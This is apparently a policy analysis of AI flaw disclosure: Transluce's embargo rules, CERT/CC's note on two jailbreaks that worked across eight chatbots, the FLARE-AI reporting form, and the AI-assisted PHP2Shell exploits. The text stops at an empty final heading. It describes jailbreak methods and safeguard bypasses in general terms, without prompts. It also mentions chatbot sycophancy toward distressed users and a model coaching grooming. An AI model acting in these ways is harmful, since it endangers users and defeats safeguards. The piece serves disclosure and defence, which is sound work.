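*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the Forum, including Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced models. According to the same paper, the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), a critical account of the members' ties to the industry, reports that the Forum had twelve members by late November 2026.

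AEF-1 sets conditions for individual evaluations. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator needs at least the ability to put open-ended queries to the system, and ideally access to the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. Transluce describes Requirement 5.4 as requiring evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. On that description, each evaluator can choose its own deadlines and exceptions.

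Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), points out that the conflict-of-interest question in the AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. An evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to be lenient about its embargoes.

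### Which flaws come with advance notice

Transluce treats a reproducible flaw as a *security vulnerability* if it meets three conditions:

- The flaw is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This category covers conventional threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Transluce also includes a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, which makes the category broader than a strict reading of NIST's SP 800-216 would allow.

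Transluce will generally tell the developer about a new security vulnerability before telling the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally disclose the vulnerability publicly within 60 days of notifying the developer. A longer embargo requires Transluce's agreement and a good-faith effort by the developer to fix the flaw.

Sixty days is shorter than the 90 days that Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI, but it is within the range that CISA says many researchers consider appropriate. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, so 60 days would have been too short in that case, though Transluce could have agreed to wait while Microsoft worked on the fix.

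*Behavioural flaws* include most of the other problems Transluce studies. Its examples range from sycophancy and deception to extremism and the sexual grooming of minors. For these it makes no promise to tell the developer first, or to publish at all. It considers three factors:

- whether a reasonable, specific fix is feasible, or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem
- whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw during a reasonable period of advance notice
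- whether keeping the flaw private in the meantime would help or harm public safety

Four hypothetical findings show what this means in practice.

| Finding | Category | Who hears first | When the public hears | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak for biological weapons, in a model the developer hosts | Security vulnerability | The developer, and perhaps others whose models may have the same flaw | Generally within 60 days of notice | The prompt and the model's answers |
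| The same jailbreak, in a model with downloadable weights | Unclear | Perhaps the developer and companies that host the model | No set time | The prompt, and perhaps the method, indefinitely |
| A chatbot that agrees with distressed users that nothing can help them | Behavioural flaw | Perhaps nobody | Whenever Transluce chooses, possibly at once | Users' personal details |
| A leak of users' files, found before release under a non-disclosure agreement | Security vulnerability | The developer | When the agreement allows, possibly never | Whatever the agreement covers |

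### Sycophancy and the case against advance notice

The case for an embargo is weak for the sycophantic chatbot. No attacker is waiting to exploit the details, and the people at risk are the chatbot's own users, who can switch to another product as soon as they or their families learn of the problem. A developer with two months' warning might use the time to retrain the model, but it might also patch only the conversations in Transluce's report and then announce that the problem no longer existed.

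Advance notice still has some value because the developer may spot mistakes. In 2026, METR showed Anthropic a draft of a review and, in response to Anthropic's comments, changed some wording and improved part of its methodology without altering any conclusions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A week would be enough for the developer to check a draft. Longer notice makes sense if the developer can act quickly, for example by going back to last month's version of the model. But users would also benefit from a warning during those days, so a feasible fix alone is not a good reason to withhold one.

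Some of the flaws on Transluce's list help malicious actors. A model that readily coaches an adult in winning a child's trust is dangerous in much the same way as a jailbreak, and a detailed report could draw offenders to that model. The third factor allows Transluce to notify the developer in such a case, but Transluce has not committed to doing so, and no deadline would apply if it gave notice.

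Transluce's funding matters because its disclosure policy leaves so much to its own judgement. Transluce reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures. But if it gave Anthropic three months' notice of a behavioural flaw and Google none, readers would want to know why, and the disclosure policy does not require it to explain.

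### Flaws that nobody knows how to fix

The condition that a specific fix be feasible can exclude the flaws that are hardest to fix from Transluce's disclosure commitments. For example, one universal jailbreak for biological weapons might use an unusual encoding that a classifier could learn to recognise within a week, while another might use patient, ordinary-sounding conversation that nobody knows how to block without also blocking legitimate biologists. The conversational jailbreak is more dangerous because it will work for longer. But it fails the condition, so on a literal reading it is a behavioural flaw, and Transluce has no commitment to warn the developer first or to publish within 60 days.

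In practice Transluce would surely warn the developer, since its policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability. But that example and the condition lead to different answers, and the policy has no rule for choosing between them.

A mitigation probably counts as a fix under the policy, because the first factor for behavioural flaws refers to cases where "near-term mitigation is not feasible". On that reading, most jailbreaks of hosted models are fixable, since the developer can usually train a classifier against the technique. Hardly any jailbreak would be fixable if a fix meant remediation in NIST's sense, because the model keeps the dangerous knowledge.

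Even then, an evaluator may be unable to tell from outside what is feasible. Nasr and colleagues did not know why repeated words made ChatGPT diverge, and no explanation appeared until 2025. Transluce also cannot simply take the developer's word. If it accepted Google's view that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, jailbreaks of Google's models would fail the condition and Google would lose its right to a head start.

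An embargo can be useful even when no repair is possible, because a developer that cannot fix a jailbreak can still watch for it, ban the accounts that use it, restrict a feature or delay its next model. The condition is based on the narrower reasoning that an embargo only gives developers time for a repair. A better test would be whether advance notice would let anybody reduce the harm. The difficulty of the fix could then affect how long the embargo lasts and how much detail Transluce publishes, without changing the category.

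Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can patch downloaded copies, so the same prompt may count as a security vulnerability in a hosted model and as a behavioural flaw in an open-weight one. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can partly fix the problem by putting filters in front of the model, although anyone who runs the model on a private computer can do so without them. Transluce therefore includes hosting platforms among those it may notify.

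A technique that Transluce publishes after a hosted model is fixed may still work on an open-weight model with the same flaw. The amount of detail Transluce can safely publish therefore depends on whichever affected model is hardest to fix.

That is a reason to withhold the method, but not the fact that the model is vulnerable. A company choosing a model for its laboratory software would want to know, as would a government considering rules for open weights. Without a deadline, a developer that has irreversibly released its weights would face less pressure than one that can fix its model in a week.

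### What Transluce may hold back

The policy has five exceptions, three of which let Transluce publish a finding while withholding parts of it. Under the *information hazard* exception, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a biological weapon. The policy specifically mentions open-weight models and other systems that cannot feasibly be patched, and it allows Transluce to give the developer more detail than the public.

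This exception is necessary but broad. It covers "information about AI systems", which could include the existence of a flaw, and it has no time limit or outside reviewer. If Transluce withholds only the prompt and the answers, readers can still learn which model failed, when the developer heard and whether it has acted, though they have to trust Transluce about the severity. If Transluce withholds the whole finding, only Transluce can hold the developer accountable.

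The *evaluation integrity* exception can make a developer more accountable. Transluce says it will try to provide specific, reproducible examples of each flaw, but it may withhold some attack prompts to check the fix. For example, it might give the developer 80 prompts chosen at random from 100 that trigger a flaw. If the updated model refuses all 80 but still responds to 15 of the other 20, the developer has blocked the examples without fixing the flaw. OpenAI's first filter for repeated words would have failed a test like this if the withheld prompts had included longer repeated strings.

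A clean result is less conclusive. If the model refuses all 20 withheld prompts, the attack could still work on as many as 14% of similar prompts (at 95% confidence). Withholding 50 would lower that figure to about 6%, but the developer would have fewer examples to learn from. The withheld prompts also become less reliable as a test once they are used on a hosted model, because Transluce has to send them to the developer's servers and cannot be sure that the developer will not train on them.

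The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government evaluator, argued for a similar compromise, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. It supported maximum transparency about evaluations but also "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would hold back insights into jailbreaks. This is partly to prevent misuse and partly to prevent *contamination*, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data and makes later scores meaningless. Other researchers then cannot repeat the whole test, but Transluce could reduce that problem by giving the withheld prompts to a second evaluator.

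The *privacy* exception lets Transluce redact sensitive personal information it finds. This does little damage to accountability, because readers can usually judge a leak by the number of people or records affected.

### Developers that lose their head start

Transluce may give no notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy offering *safe harbour*, a promise not to take action against researchers who act in good faith. It may also withhold notice from a developer with a pattern of retaliating against researchers or evaluators. This gives companies a reason to adopt reasonable policies and protects Transluce from a company that might respond to a private report with a legal threat.

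Some of the harm falls on the company's users, who did not write its disclosure policy, because attackers may learn of the flaw before it is fixed. Transluce can limit the harm by leaving out the method, and it can still choose to notify the company.

A developer that offers safe harbour still gets the 60-day disclosure period even if it never responds to emails, but it is unlikely to get an extension because that requires an agreement.

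### Agreements that override the policy

The exception for binding agreements weakens accountability the most. A developer may require Transluce to sign a non-disclosure agreement in exchange for privileged access, and that agreement may prevent Transluce from following its own policy. Transluce promises to try in good faith to follow the spirit of the policy within those limits, but it doesn't commit to telling the public when an agreement has prevented it from publishing.

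In the last case in the table, Transluce finds that an unreleased model leaks users' files. The 60-day limit does not apply because the system is not yet public. If the developer releases the model without fixing the leak, the limit should begin to apply, but the agreement still takes precedence. Users would be exposed to a flaw that Transluce knew about but could not disclose.

Transluce refuses any funding that would give a funder editorial control over its work. It has no such rule about access, so a developer could use an access agreement to gain some of the control it could not buy with a grant. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) treats contracted research as second-party evaluation and uses "third-party" for work done without a contract with the developer. By that definition, it is at best unclear whether an evaluation under a non-disclosure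 agreement counts as third-party.

METR's recent work for Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. For the assessment that followed, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

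METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR needed the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The assessment concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, not vulnerabilities, but the same right would suit a disclosure policy. Transluce could refuse to sign any agreement that did not let it state that it had found a flaw, when it had told the developer, and whether the agreement prevented it from disclosing the rest.

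That would also be consistent with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), which called for evaluators who work inside AI companies to keep full editorial control and to be open about the terms of their access.

### Other evaluators' policies

METR does not appear to have published a vulnerability disclosure policy, although it is a founding member of the Forum and requirement 5.4 calls for one. In a February 2026 post, METR explained that it protects secrets by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. This helps prevent leaks, but developers cannot learn from it how long METR would wait before publishing a flaw.

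FAR.AI doesn't seem to have published a policy either, though it practises a form of coordinated disclosure. Its post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that its testers fully bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that OpenAI mitigated the flaw before releasing the model. FAR.AI planned to share more after "a responsible disclosure period", whose length it did not specify. Transluce's 60-day limit would not have covered this finding, because GPT-5 was unreleased when FAR.AI tested it, but a policy like Transluce's would have let readers know what to expect for a released model.

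Companies that sell AI security services have been more willing to publish their disclosure rules. HiddenLayer has a policy for the vulnerabilities its researchers discover. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is more exact than Transluce's about extensions. It generally allows up to 30 days if there is meaningful progress, such as a patch ready to test, and Mindgard may renew the extension if progress continues. Transluce could adopt this standard, because a patch is easier to check than a claim of "good-faith effort".

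Transluce's policy is unusual in covering behavioural flaws, which are the subject of much of Transluce's work. Its Mental Health Behavior Report, for example, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the policy does not commit Transluce to state in such a report whether the developer had advance notice, how long it had or which exceptions applied. It also does not provide for a count of the findings Transluce has withheld. An annual line such as "nine developers notified, six findings published, two withheld as hazardous, one under an agreement" would let outsiders see how often Transluce applies the exceptions instead of the rule, without revealing anything useful to attackers.

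## FLARE-AI and flaws shared by several developers' models

A jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot often works on others with little change, but the person who finds it usually tells only one company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a conscientious researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more. On 1 July 2026 they released a demonstration of FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a website that turns one set of answers into a report many organisations can use.

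*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the website, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement may be an exception.

### Two jailbreaks and eight chatbots

CERT/CC dealt with a shared flaw in the spring of 2025. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) describes two techniques that worked on most of the leading chatbots with almost identical wording. David Kuszmar reported the first, which relies on a fictional scenario and affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which relies on an indirectly worded request and affected all of these except Meta AI.

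CERT/CC published the note on 25 April. The developers had very different amounts of time to prepare for it:

| Developer | Notified (2025) | Notice before publication | Response in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | Statement of 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 days | None |
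| Microsoft | No date | Unknown | None |

Fifty days is within the range that CISA says many researchers consider appropriate, but 17 days is shorter. The note does not explain why Meta and X were notified later. It lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but does not list Microsoft among the companies notified, so either CERT/CC reached Microsoft some other way or nobody told it.

DeepSeek said that the report described a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and that the model had made up the system prompt and internal parameters in the example. It did not deny that the jailbreak worked, but CERT/CC listed DeepSeek's status as "Not Affected" for one jailbreak and "Unknown" for the other. In the text of the same note, CERT/CC named DeepSeek as affected by both.

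The note also reports that various vendors made statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But it reproduces only DeepSeek's statement and does not name the vendors that made changes, so someone who used Gemini or Claude at work could not learn from it whether either was still vulnerable.

CERT/CC had received a clearer answer from a single developer three months earlier. Its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covered another jailbreak that Kuszmar had reported. Cullen, who wrote both notes, included a reply in which OpenAI thanked the reporter and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust. The reply shows that OpenAI had read the report, although it does not amount to a fix.

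In the April note, CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own but warned that the number of systems affected made an attack more likely. Anthropic's draft severity scale would not reflect this added risk, because its "breadth" axis does not include the number of developers whose models a jailbreak affects.

### From flaw disclosure to a coordination centre

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's 2024 proposal to extend disclosure beyond security, mainly addresses which flaws people should be able to report and who settles disputes about them. Hundreds of red-teamers tried the idea at the hacker conference DEF CON that year. The organisers gave them documents stating a model's intended use and scope, the red-teamers submitted reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel ruled on disagreements.

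In this process, a panel judges a model against its developer's stated intentions. The same answer could therefore be a flaw in one company's model and acceptable in another's, and a panel that finds a flaw in one model has no reason to contact other companies.

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard flaw report and better infrastructure for sending it to everyone affected. Stanford CRFM describes the main part of that infrastructure as an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and route them to the data providers, developers and others who could help with a fix.

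There were two reasons for wanting a central body. Revealing a flaw before everyone has fixed it is riskier when the flaw transfers between models. Companies also often build a general-purpose model into their products without telling the public, so no reporter could list every business to warn. FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and some of the routing but has no staff to negotiate with developers.

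### What twelve reporting systems ask for

Before building the form, Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors compared 12 existing systems, including channels run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the CERT/CC and CISA forms, and public collections such as the AI Incident Database. They identified five problems, each of which FLARE-AI is meant to solve.

| Problem | Evidence | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
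| Reporters cannot find the right channel | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and fewer still knew about the coordinators | A sortable guide to 15 places to report |
| Scope is unclear and categories clash | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts three in its bounty programme | It accepts every kind of flaw |
| Forms ask for too little or too much | OpenAI's bounty form has 7 fields, and one run by the non-profit MITRE has 53 | Six required fields and up to 30 in all |
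| Recipients do not share | Reporters fill in several forms with largely the same information | One report for many recipients |
| Forms ignore material that is illegal to possess | Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on its form | A screening question and separate instructions |

Incomplete reports can cause as much trouble as missing ones. A report that names only "Claude", for example, could refer to any of several models, with or without extended reasoning, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave other details to an open text box. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask about the reporter's publication plans, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

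The comparison covers forms and stated policies, not what happens to a report afterwards. The team credited eight of the 12 systems with some process for sharing or coordination, including Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's, but found little sign of developers sharing with competitors. It looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks, which lets reporters tell other developers.

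### Forty-nine experts and a shorter form

Between June and August 2025, the team showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The list does not include anyone from DeepSeek, Mistral, Microsoft or xAI, whose chatbots all appeared in CERT/CC's April note. Those companies may have needs that the form does not meet, and a shared system is much less useful if they ignore it.

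Some of the security researchers tested the prototype by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. They wanted a short form, while the organisations that receive reports wanted details. The team compromised by requiring little information and showing further questions only where they apply. It also added an "unknown" option for questions such as which model was involved.

Another change was to rate the severity of harm to individuals and to society separately. Academics had pointed out that sycophancy might look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions. Separate ratings suit behavioural flaws better than CVSS does.

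### How FLARE-AI sorts and sends a report

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which further questions appear and sort reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. For example, a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would be a vulnerability, and a chatbot that gives dangerously wrong medical advice but has not yet hurt anyone would be a hazard. Reporters do not need to know these terms or decide whether a jailbreak meets NIST's definition of a vulnerability.

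The questions are still harder to answer than they look. The paper's sample report concerns researchers who extracted part of the internal weights of OpenAI models through the company's API, its interface for programmers. The answer given to the question about harm is "yes", although the only attack described is the researchers' own test. Another reporter could reasonably have answered "no", and the report would have followed a different path.

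At the end, the reporter gets a file in JSON, a common text format that labels each piece of information. A second version, JSON-LD, links those labels to shared definitions, so a recipient's software can identify which entry is an AI system and which is the organisation that made it. FLARE-AI can also convert reports into formats that CERT/CC and other recipients already use. This mostly saves clerical work, since an analyst still has to read the description and try the attack.

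The website then suggests recipients. If the reporter has named a model, it selects the model's developer and adds coordinators and databases according to the type of flaw. The reporter can change the selection, or download the file and send it privately. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy by default, which avoids creating a single store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. However, this makes it hard to detect reports that describe the same jailbreak in slightly different words, so each recipient has to remove the duplicates.

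Automatic routing also depends on what the reporter knows. Someone who has tried a jailbreak only on ChatGPT may name only ChatGPT, and the website cannot detect that it also works on Gemini. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that reporters rarely look across all the vendors that might share a weakness. CERT/CC's analysts could do that for them, which makes CERT/CC a more valuable recipient for reports of shared flaws than any one developer.

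### A sample report

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets three companies' chatbots to write convincing phishing emails, and tries it 20 times on each. The table shows her report beside the items NIST suggests in SP 800-216.

| NIST's item | Closest FLARE-AI field | Her entry |
|---|---|---|
| Product and versions | AI system and version | Chatbots A, B and C, on their websites. Versions unknown. |
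| Host or network interface | Session identifiers | Links to all 60 conversations |
| Type of vulnerability | Flaw classification | No known harm; open to misuse. Vulnerability. |
| Possible root cause | Responsible factors | Unknown |
| Proof of concept or other evidence | Evidence files, each with a description | The prompt and three redacted answers |
| Steps to reproduce | Steps and statistics | Worked 18 times on A, 11 on B and 3 on C |
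| Impact and severity | Impact categories, with severity for individuals and for society | Fraud. Medium for each victim, high for society. |
| Scope and other affected products | Affected systems and prevalence | All three, and perhaps others |
| Disclosure plans | Intent, timeline and channels | Will publish after 60 days, without the prompt |
| No equivalent | Policies the flaw may violate, and groups affected | All three companies' rules on fraud; the public |

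The NIST and FLARE-AI lists overlap almost completely, and a reporter could meet most of NIST's suggestions by filling in FLARE-AI's optional fields. FLARE-AI adds questions about people and company policies, which matter for flaws that don't involve breaking into a system. However, the details that help most with a language model, such as the number of attempts, are optional. If the researcher had tried her prompt only once on chatbot C, she would have had an 85% chance of concluding that C was safe, and its developer might never have received the report.

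She should also put an exact publication date in the description. The timeline in the paper's sample report is "Short-term (1-30 days)", which is too vague for three companies that need to finish work by the same day.

### Material that is illegal to possess

Image generators can produce child sexual abuse material, and in many places possessing it is a crime, even as evidence of a flaw. A researcher who attached such an image to an ordinary report could break the law, and so could everyone who received it. Google sends people who find illegal content to a separate legal form, but most of the systems in the survey have no such instructions.

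FLARE-AI therefore stops a report if the reporter answers "yes" to the screening question, and directs them to specialised authorities. Similar guidance appears if the reporter later selects a related category, such as harm to children. Child-safety experts had recommended sending detailed evidence to bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. They also suggested allowing a second report through FLARE-AI, with no images, prompts or detailed description.

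The paper describes blocking these reports entirely, which is the safer choice for a new website run by researchers. But the developer may then hear about the problem late or not at all. A form that recorded only the model, the date and the category of risk would let the developer start investigating without receiving anything illegal. For this reason, some of the experts favoured restricting the report to fixed fields.

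### Who receives reports now

Many more organisations were consulted about FLARE-AI than are connected to it to receive reports. At the July launch, Zhu and colleagues said that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, and did not name them. For the rest, the demonstration produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. Carnegie Mellon University identifies one connection, to CERT/CC's VINCE platform. CERT/CC and the university's AI security team review the reports sent there and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design FLARE-AI, but that does not show that they accept its reports.

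The team does not appear to have published any usage figures since July, so nobody outside it can tell whether use has grown. Even the team may not know, because people can download a report and email it themselves. Monthly counts of reports received, duplicates and confirmed flaws from each connected organisation would show whether use is growing, without revealing any jailbreak.

Wider use of FLARE-AI would also bring problems. The WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) quotes the AI evaluator Rumman Chowdhury, who is concerned about a flood of reports, many of them minor. This is likely because FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw covers behaviour that violates even an implicit policy. A careless report sent to ten recipients also wastes the time of all ten. Requiring reports addressed to several developers to state a success rate would filter out some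 of these without adding much work for serious testers.

Chowdhury also said that reporting schemes need credible organisations behind them, and Congress has considered providing one. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on 18 June, after consulting members of the FLARE-AI group. The House science committee passed it the same month. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would direct NIST to run a voluntary reporting programme and set up a national database of AI flaws, or adapt an existing one. Its definition of a flaw is nearly the same as FLARE-AI's.

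The bill also calls for NIST to support norms for when to publish, but it does not require developers to answer reports or fix anything. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Leaks and uneven repairs

Each additional recipient of a jailbreak report could leak it. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking a report during an embargo, telling one developer would carry a 1% risk and telling twelve would carry about 11% (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). The real probabilities are unknown and surely differ between organisations. Telling a developer whose model is vulnerable adds risk but gives its users some protection, whereas sending the prompt to an incident database protects nobody until the fix is out.

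FLARE-AI's design partly allows for this. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues describe access controls that give developers full technical details and incident databases only public information. But according to the launch post, the website preselects databases along with developers and coordinators. For an unfixed jailbreak, it would be safer to leave public databases unselected until the embargo ends.

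Developers also respond at different speeds. One might train a classifier within a week, while another needs two months or never replies. Ending the embargo at the first fix exposes everyone who uses the slower companies' models, but waiting for the last fix lets the least responsive company control the date.

A fixed date avoids both problems if everyone gets fair notice. Ahmed and colleagues did this in their work on extracting books by telling four developers on the same day. If CERT/CC had given X the same 50 days as OpenAI, publication would have been delayed until 28 May, and OpenAI would have had 83 days. Publishing in April was defensible for jailbreaks that CERT/CC rated as low severity, but it would have been hard to justify for a weapons jailbreak.

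### Who chooses the date

FLARE-AI lets the reporter state a disclosure date but makes no one responsible for getting recipients to agree to it. A researcher who sends a report to twelve developers could receive twelve replies with different requests, different disclosure terms, and different promises of legal protection, if any. Developers can't make their competitors wait, so one might announce its fix early and alert attackers to a technique that still works on other developers' models.

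A coordinator is better placed to choose the publication date, because it can see which developers have responded and has no product to protect. The researcher should include CERT/CC whenever she thinks a jailbreak affects more than one company, and let it set the date. This could slow disclosure, since Katie Moussouris has raised concerns about CERT/CC's staffing. If the jailbreak is dangerous, the researcher should also contact the developers directly on the same day and tell each of them that CERT/CC is handling publication.

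In the phishing example, suppose she reports to all three developers and CERT/CC on 12 October, with publication due on 11 December. Developer A blocks the jailbreak on 16 October and B on 20 November, but C never answers. In October, A can tell its customers that it has improved its safeguards, without describing the technique. On 11 December, CERT/CC can publish the notification dates and the state of each fix, but keep the prompt secret because it still works on C. C's customers would then know that their chatbot was vulnerable and that C had 60 days to respond.

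## Software flaws found by AI models and the deadlines for publishing them

AI developers now both receive and send vulnerability reports, because their models find flaws in other people's software. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run in which one of the company's models confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them. Each flaw lets someone with limited access to a machine gain more control of it. The run cost $1.2 million in usage charges, or about $1,270 per flaw.

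In these cases the AI company decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and someone else has to fix it, often a small group of volunteers with far less money than the company.

### Two flaws in PHP

PHP is the programming language behind WordPress, Wikipedia and an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in how PHP handles failed requests. In one, if a request hit its memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave incomplete internal data behind and later treat it as valid. In the other, an error could leave PHP with a pointer to an earlier request's memory, which a later request might then use. An attacker who triggered either flaw could run code on some servers without logging in. Both scored 9.2 on CVSS version 4.0.

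According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), PHP's developers had known about the memory problem since 2024, when one of them noticed it while fixing something an outside audit had found. The security team drafted several repairs, but each one risked slowing PHP down, breaking existing programs or forcing changes on the makers of add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. Nobody had found a way to exploit the problem, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, calls this "a structural failure".

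AI models made an attack practical. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) explain in *PHP2Shell*, the security company Wiz's account, that an exploit had to chain several flaws together and adapt to each server's memory layout. With leading AI models, they could build working exploits for several applications in hours.

The security company Calif found the flaw first, through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that began in June 2026 and gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that Trail of Bits engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI has security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them.

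| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins auditing PHP. |
| 11 August | Calif reports an attack that uses the memory flaw. OpenAI separately reports the same root cause. |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further attacks. |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further attacks. |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The flaws' CVE identifiers circulate online. PHP announces a critical release for the next day. |
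| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned. |
| 23 October | Another critical PHP flaw becomes public before a fix exists. |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws. |

### How the embargo ended

OpenAI says in its October account, *Patch the Planet*, that it led a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security providers for two months, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. Firms such as Cloudflare used the time to prepare filters that could block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. OpenAI and its partners also brought in the White House, CISA and international partners.

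The flaws stayed secret for 70 days. On the afternoon of 20 October, the two CVE identifiers began circulating online, and the Foundation brought the release forward from 22 October. It could not publish immediately because it was still packaging the fix. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes two further mistakes. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Then Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the patch in advance, released it to its own customers hours early. The Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

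Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process a model in some ways but says it broke down at the critical moment. That seems fair, although the embargo may have failed earlier than anyone involved realised. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. Whoever made them had either found the flaw independently or heard about it privately. The Foundation wrote that coordination had worked well until two days before the planned release, which suggests it did not know about these attempts.

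It is still unclear how much damage attackers did. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others had temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. According to Arghire, mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, and Greig reports that Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the flaws. On 19 November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited" without giving evidence. These accounts suggest many attempts but do not show how many succeeded. Even if few did, that would not make the precautions a mistake, since sites that were offline or behind a filter were harder to attack.

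The first fix for PHP2Shell was also incomplete, and new updates had to address it, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Tzadik and colleagues had written on 21 October, four weeks before that report, that the patch fixed the problem at its core and eliminated all variants. One of the flaws due for repair in November had been public since 23 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), so attackers had almost four weeks to use it before a patch came out.

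### Three sets of deadlines

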